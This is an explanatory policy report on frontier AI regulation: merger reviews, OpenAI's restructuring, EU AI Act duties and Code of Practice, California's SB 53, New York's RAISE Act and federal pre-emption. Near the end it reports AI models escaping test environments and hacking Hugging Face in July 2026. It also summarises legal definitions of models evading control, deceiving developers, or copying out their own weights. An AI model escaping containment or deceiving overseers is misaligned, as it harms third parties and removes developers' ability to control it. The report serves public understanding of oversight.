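In January 2024 the European Commission began to examine whether EU merger law covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and France's competition authority opened a wider inquiry into AI the next month, as the FTC notes. EU merger law generally requires lasting control, a higher standard than Britain's test of material influence. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, but that the Commission would ask more about the exclusive terms. Seven member states had also asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves.

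Germany's Federal Cartel Office faced the same timing problem as the CMA. It decided in November 2023 that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that OpenAI then had too little business in Germany for the deal to need approval. A year later it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team amounted to a merger, but one that did not need approval because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

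Competition authorities can also act against a dominant company's conduct even without a merger. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had abused its position by shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. That case concerns developers' access to users and could benefit a frontier AI developer such as OpenAI. The FTC's 2026 investigation of safety claims, by contrast, is based on consumer-protection law.

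### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns. As it grew, it wanted to raise money on more conventional terms. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that sells ordinary shares but has a stated public purpose.

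A charity's assets must serve its purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California enforce that rule in their states. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charitable assets held in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own.

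OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In April 2025, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI had agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October 2025 the two attorneys general dropped their objections in return for a set of commitments. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not challenge the plan in court.

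The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement together contain these main conditions:

- **Control:** the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and it must approve any sale of the company or change to its mission.
- **Mission:** the company has the same mission as the nonprofit and publishes the charter of principles it will use to carry it out.
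- **Safety decisions:** on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- **Power to stop a release:** the Safety and Security Committee stays part of the nonprofit and can halt a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release.
- **Separation:** the committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
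- **Independence:** most of the company's directors must be independent, and directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties.
- **Resources:** the company gives the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge.
- **Young users:** OpenAI continues to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
- **Reporting:** the company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior members are available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
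- **Notice:** California gets 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the mission, weaker rights for itself or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These commitments bind OpenAI more firmly than its voluntary pledges to the White House. A court in San Francisco settles disputes over the California agreement, and neither side can end it alone. The committee already had the power to halt a release, because the nonprofit's board had set out its authority in September 2024. California must get notice of material changes to that authority, but the agreement does not let officials stop a model themselves.

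The nonprofit's control of the company also depends on its willingness to use its rights. That control lasts only while it keeps a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The company's board judges whether its own directors are independent, and people who sit on both boards have to supervise decisions they helped to make. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had full legal authority but could not make its dismissal of Altman last once employees and the largest investor opposed it.

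In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, called the result "a substantial improvement" but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates also raised concerns about the deal. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. That stake could support the nonprofit's independence, but it also gives the nonprofit a financial interest in the company's growth.

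The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to restructure. Its size made restructuring attractive and raised the stakes, but an equally large company without a charitable parent would not have needed their consent. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, and Google, an ordinary business, have no such parent, so neither could face the same demand.

### The case for competition law

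Competition law has a practical advantage over most proposals for AI regulation because the powers already exist. The FTC and CMA obtained contracts and internal documents that the developers had never published, and neither had to define a dangerous model first. The concern also continued after the US administration changed, since Khan and Ferguson both wanted to stop the largest technology companies from controlling AI developers.

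Competition may also benefit safety. A developer that depends on one investor for money and computing power may find it hard to delay a product that the investor wants to sell. If it can get these elsewhere, its managers have more freedom to put safety first. Customers and governments can also more easily drop a careless developer when there are good alternatives.

But a developer with more freedom will not necessarily be more cautious. If it has several strong competitors, it may release a model sooner for fear of losing customers, and an agreement among developers to slow down might break competition law. Officials cannot weigh such risks under the legal test. In the Inflection case, the CMA asked whether users would lose a worthwhile alternative to ChatGPT and Copilot, and whether business customers would lose a supplier. It had no reason to ask how Inflection's models could be misused,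 or whether Microsoft would test them more carefully. An authority would therefore clear a merger that left competition intact even if it put a dangerous model under worse management, and could block one that would have improved the model's security.

Safety rules could weaken competition if only the largest companies can afford to comply. Ferguson has warned that hasty regulation would entrench those companies.

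## EU obligations for general-purpose AI models, 2024 to July 2026

While competition authorities were examining the cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, the European Union passed the AI Act, which places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees compliance, but it could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026.

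### A late addition to the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal divided AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A system's category depended largely on its purpose. Software that ranked job applicants was high-risk, for example, while a customer-service chatbot only had to tell people they were talking to a machine. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, so it fitted no single category. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on such models during the negotiations.

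The Council agreed its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left most of the detail for later. In June 2023, when ChatGPT was in wide use, the Parliament voted for specific duties on developers.

Developers tried to keep these duties light. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. According to Reuters, France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 to replace binding rules for models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no sanctions. They wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. France and Germany were home to two promising developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had both argued for lighter rules. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on binding duties that a company could meet by following a code of practice.

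### The two tiers

The Act's duties fall on "providers", the companies that put a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. All providers of such models have four duties under Article 53, as the European Commission publishes it:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
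- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have reserved their rights against the mining of their works;
- publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template.

Only the summary has to be public. Providers of open-source models whose weights anyone can download are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Since 31 July 2026, companies that build on a model have been able to complain to the European Commission if they think its provider has broken the rules, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

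Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models using up-to-date methods, including attacks meant to expose flaws. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models and the hardware that holds them. Under the Act's definition, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

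Under *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It says its criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools.

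The test takes account of a company's commercial size through its number of users, but otherwise concerns capability. Under an annex to the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is only one criterion, so the Commission need not designate a popular model with modest abilities.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that the model does not pose one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also move a dangerous model below the threshold into the upper tier. These exceptions partly answer the complaint that training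 compute is a poor measure of danger. But officials may not notice a small dangerous model until it is on the market, whereas a developer will know at once that its model is over the threshold.

The threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which in 2024 came from "a handful of companies", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Training such a model then cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold as methods and hardware improve, but the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in July 2026.

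### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what counts as "undue delay". The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that would specify both, and published it as the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, help providers comply with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is for models with systemic risk. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turn the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments.

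The developer first writes a safety framework that sets out risk tiers, the safeguards it will need at each tier, and an estimate of when one of its models will pass the highest tier any has reached. It must also state in the framework whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to proceed with a model. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It then reviews the framework at least once a year and checks whether it has followed it. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, by contrast, companies promised to publish frameworks but did not have to show a regulator the parts they left out.

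**Identifying risks.** Every signer must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, using what it knows about similar models and past incidents. For each risk, it must write scenarios describing how the risk could lead to harm.

**Analysis.** The developer then gathers evidence on each risk. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as research papers, expert interviews and forecasts. The rest comes from testing the model, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected abilities. The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a word such as "moderate", so two companies' estimates may be impossible to compare.

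**Acceptance.** The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. Suppose a developer sets its next tier for cyberattacks at breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. In tests, the model completes nine of the ten stages of such an attack, which puts it just below the tier. But the tests may not have shown its full ability, and users may later give it better tools. The developer must allow a safety margin for both possibilities, and may have to treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

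The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold, restrict or withdraw it where necessary. Safeguards against misuse might include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or limiting access to vetted users. The developer must also protect the model from thieves and dishonest employees, unless someone else has already released a more capable model for anyone to download.

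The developer must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail, describes its safeguards and their limits, and includes all relevant test results. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first supplies its reasons for proceeding. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

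**External evaluation.** Independent external evaluators must test the model as part of the assessment, with two exceptions. A company may skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It may also skip it if it searched early but found no qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty in its safety margin. The company must justify either exception in its model report. The first exception could excuse many minor upgrades, while the second depends on how many qualified evaluators there are and how hard the company looks for them.

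After release, a company must give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not take legal action against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The company no longer has to provide this access if the model is as safe as a reference model.

**Incidents.** The deadline for the first report to the AI Office depends on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to:

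| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report on any safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than the Code's in every case except damage to infrastructure. The Code's longer deadlines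 give a company time to find out what its model did, but other developers may be running models with the same flaw in the meantime.

### Who signed, and why some did not

Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Signing mainly helps companies because the Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signers less paperwork and more legal certainty.

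The European Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version had 28; eight of those names, including Lawise and Humane Technology, no longer appear, and one has been added. The total matters little for safety, because most of the signatories do not develop frontier models and the safety chapter would not apply to them.

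xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His second point has some basis, because the Code asks for free access for outside researchers and forecasts of when a company will reach its next risk tier, and Article 55 mentions neither. The Code is voluntary, so it cannot add to Meta's legal duties, but the AI Office is likely to use it as a benchmark when it judges other ways of complying with the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe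 and expose trade secrets.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on either version of the list, but the Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

By 2025 the Commission was under pressure to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. For AI, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act and two other laws. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

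The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies that already had image, audio, video or text generators on the market by August 2026 got four more months to mark their output as artificial. The legislators said they postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them.

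The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. The threshold, the two tiers and the August 2026 start of enforcement also stayed the same. Companies that had models on the market before the duties began still have until 2027 to make them comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

Two other changes do affect frontier AI developers. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU; it now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The Omnibus also confirms that companies are presumed compliant if they follow an official European standard, but not if they follow a code. Signing a code therefore offers less legal protection than companies might have hoped.

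When the same corporate group makes an AI system and its underlying model, the AI Office now also supervises the system in most cases, with exceptions that include systems for critical infrastructure and law enforcement. OpenAI, for example, deals mainly with the AI Office for both ChatGPT and the models behind it, instead of with authorities in up to 27 countries. This may be simpler for developers, but it makes supervision depend heavily on the AI Office's staff. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount.

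### Do the duties burden European companies?

The costs of compliance could favour large American developers. A company needs testers, security engineers and lawyers however many customers it has. If these cost $10 million a year, they would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in annual sales, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An American developer can also keep a model out of Europe if compliance costs too much, but a European developer that did so would give up its home market.

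The Act reduces this disadvantage in several ways. Most European AI companies build on other developers' models, and the European Commission argues in its *General FAQ* that its guidelines let them do this without an excessive burden. Under those guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Code lets smaller developers write less detailed model reports. Foreign competitors that sell in the EU have the same duties as European companies. Mistral AI, which had argued for lighter rules in 2023, signed the whole Code.

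The burden also depends on how much the Code adds to what developers already do. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared its third draft with leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice, but even a minimum can exceed what some companies do now. If the Code mostly describes what leading companies were already doing, it adds little burden but also does little for safety, except by making it harder for them to stop, whereas demanding much more would increase both the burden and the possible benefit.

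Much of the criticism of the Act as overregulation is about parts other than its rules for frontier models. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because it delayed the demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. That complaint doesn't apply to the frontier-model rules, which have a different purpose and affect far fewer companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the Omnibus as a way to help companies while preserving the law's main provisions. Legislators trying to cut costs left Articles 51 to 55 alone, which suggests that they did not see those duties as the main problem, though they may also have been reluctant to reopen a hard-won compromise.

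### Can developers assess themselves?

The opposite objection is that the Code leaves the most important judgements to the developer. The developer defines its own risk tiers, estimates the risk, chooses the safety margin and decides whether to release the model. Each of these choices affects its revenue. A developer under pressure from a competitor could set a tier slightly too high, or accept weak evidence that a model falls below it, without breaking any explicit rule.

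External evaluators are a partial check, but they do not conduct an audit in the strict sense, because they need not conclude whether the company has followed the Code. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts in which between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The survey measured opinions rather than results, and audits can be technically feasible even if there are too few auditors to carry them out.

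Defenders of self-assessment can reply that developers know their models best and that a fixed official test would soon be out of date. The Code also makes self-assessment easier to challenge, because a company has to write down its risk tiers before release, explain how it reached its decision and show the AI Office samples of the evidence. Under the White House pledges of 2023, outsiders had only what companies chose to publish. Officials can now compare developers' reasoning and ask why one accepts a risk that another does not.

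That advantage depends on what officials do with the reports. In the year before enforcement began, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it, but it did not name any model that a developer had changed or delayed as a result. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were rigorous or whether the dialogues improved them. Until August 2026, a developer that disagreed with the AI Office could ignore its advice without risking a fine. From then on, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act allowed the Commission to demand information, test and restrict models, and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information late that month, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern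 mit Modell-Rückruf*.

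## US state transparency laws and the federal attempt to override them, 2025 to 2026

California passed the first US law written specifically for frontier AI developers about two months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. New York followed in December 2025. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither lets officials block a model. Republicans in Congress and President Trump have tried to stop states from regulating AI, but so far Congress has not passed a law that would do so.

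### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group to propose a policy on frontier models. California legislators drew on its report for a narrower bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, whereas SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases.

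The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later training counts towards the total, so the law covers a company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it. The stricter duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory can qualify because of its parent company's revenue.

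Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
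- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the company's response to incidents and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice, but it is legally required to follow the framework it publishes. If it materially revises the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

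When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

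Companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law keeps them confidential.

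Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
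- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption, so a company that misreads its framework in good faith can still break the law.

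The law protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from this protection. Employees with no responsibility for safety incidents must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

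Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A single fine is therefore a weak deterrent, but fines for repeated violations would add up, and a company officially found to have ignored its own safety rules might lose customers.

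The earlier bill would also have required large developers, starting in 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Lawmakers dropped this requirement. Under the final law, a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to disclose that.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency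 bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. Hochul signed the amended law on 27 March 2026.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the definitions and most of the duties in California's law, including the ban on misleading statements. It has no audit requirement or whistleblower section.

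| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for stricter duties | More than $500m in the previous year | More than $500m in the previous year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
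| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
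| Who sues for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York gives its regulator more power. The new office can write rules, including ones that require further reports or publications, so it could require more of developers without another vote of the legislature. Large developers pay for the office's work, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement naming their main owners and contacts. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. This is registration rather than licensing, because officials do not assess the model before accepting the statement.

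A developer can probably satisfy both states with one framework and one system card. Incident reports are harder to combine because the deadlines differ. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. From 2027, New York will allow only three days, and its deadline will in practice govern any model that operates in both states.

### What companies have published, and the first disputes

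Developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models into risk categories and specifies safeguards for each. The public knows much less about incidents and internal use, because those reports go to the state in confidence. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised incident totals.

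The first alleged breach came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

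OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

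The dispute shows one reason it is hard to make companies obey rules they write themselves. A precise framework gives a prosecutor something to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write a vague one. California can punish a developer for publishing no framework, but SB 53 doesn't say how precise one must be. New York's requirement that developers describe their methods "in detail" might help, and so might rules from its new office. An auditor could also have identified the ambiguity before it mattered.

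A larger gap appeared in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that none of these events triggered a duty under SB 53. The statute's definitions could explain why. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and a cyberattack that injures nobody must normally cause more than $1 billion of damage. An escape could still count if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the developer is the first to judge whether it did. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, sets a five-day reporting deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured.

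In August OpenAI asked California to amend the law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to cover conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face attack. The amendment would also impose on OpenAI's competitors a duty that OpenAI might have to accept anyway after such an incident, so the request is weaker evidence of its general attitude to regulation than it seems.

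California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal doctrine than SB 53 and does not depend on the new law's definition of an incident.

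### The failed moratorium and the December 2025 order

The federal effort began before either state law existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators tried to keep a version by tying it to federal broadband funding, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trump then acted alone. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on states in the meantime:

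- The attorney general was to create a task force within 30 days with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution.
- States on the list were to lose part of their federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law.
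- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires a model to alter truthful outputs.

None of this repealed a state law. The US Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties, and regulations that agencies issue under power from Congress override conflicting state laws. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials and does not override state law by itself. To override SB 53, those officials must find an existing federal statute that conflicts with it, persuade a court that it violates the Constitution, or get a new statute from Congress.

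Each route has obstacles. The FCC would have to show that its powers, which mainly concern communications by wire and radio, extend to AI models. An FTC policy statement gives the agency's reading of its statute, and a court can disagree. Withholding federal money might persuade a state to stop enforcing a law, but the state could accept the loss and keep the law. Because Congress controls federal spending, a state could also challenge funding conditions that Congress had not authorised.

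The administration argues that states unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce when their laws reach beyond their borders. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork production, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A free speech argument may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation probably violated the First Amendment. A developer could similarly object to having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California could answer that SB 53 concerns product safety, on which states have long required disclosure, and that the developer decides what its framework contains.

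### What Congress and the courts have done since

The December order called for a legislative proposal, and the White House published a framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to pre-empt burdensome state AI laws and, in particular, to stop states from regulating model development. The order had already ruled out pre-empting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, a state's own purchase and use of AI, and most data centre matters. These exceptions make a bill easier to pass, but they do not protect SB 53, because it mainly covers how developers build and test models.

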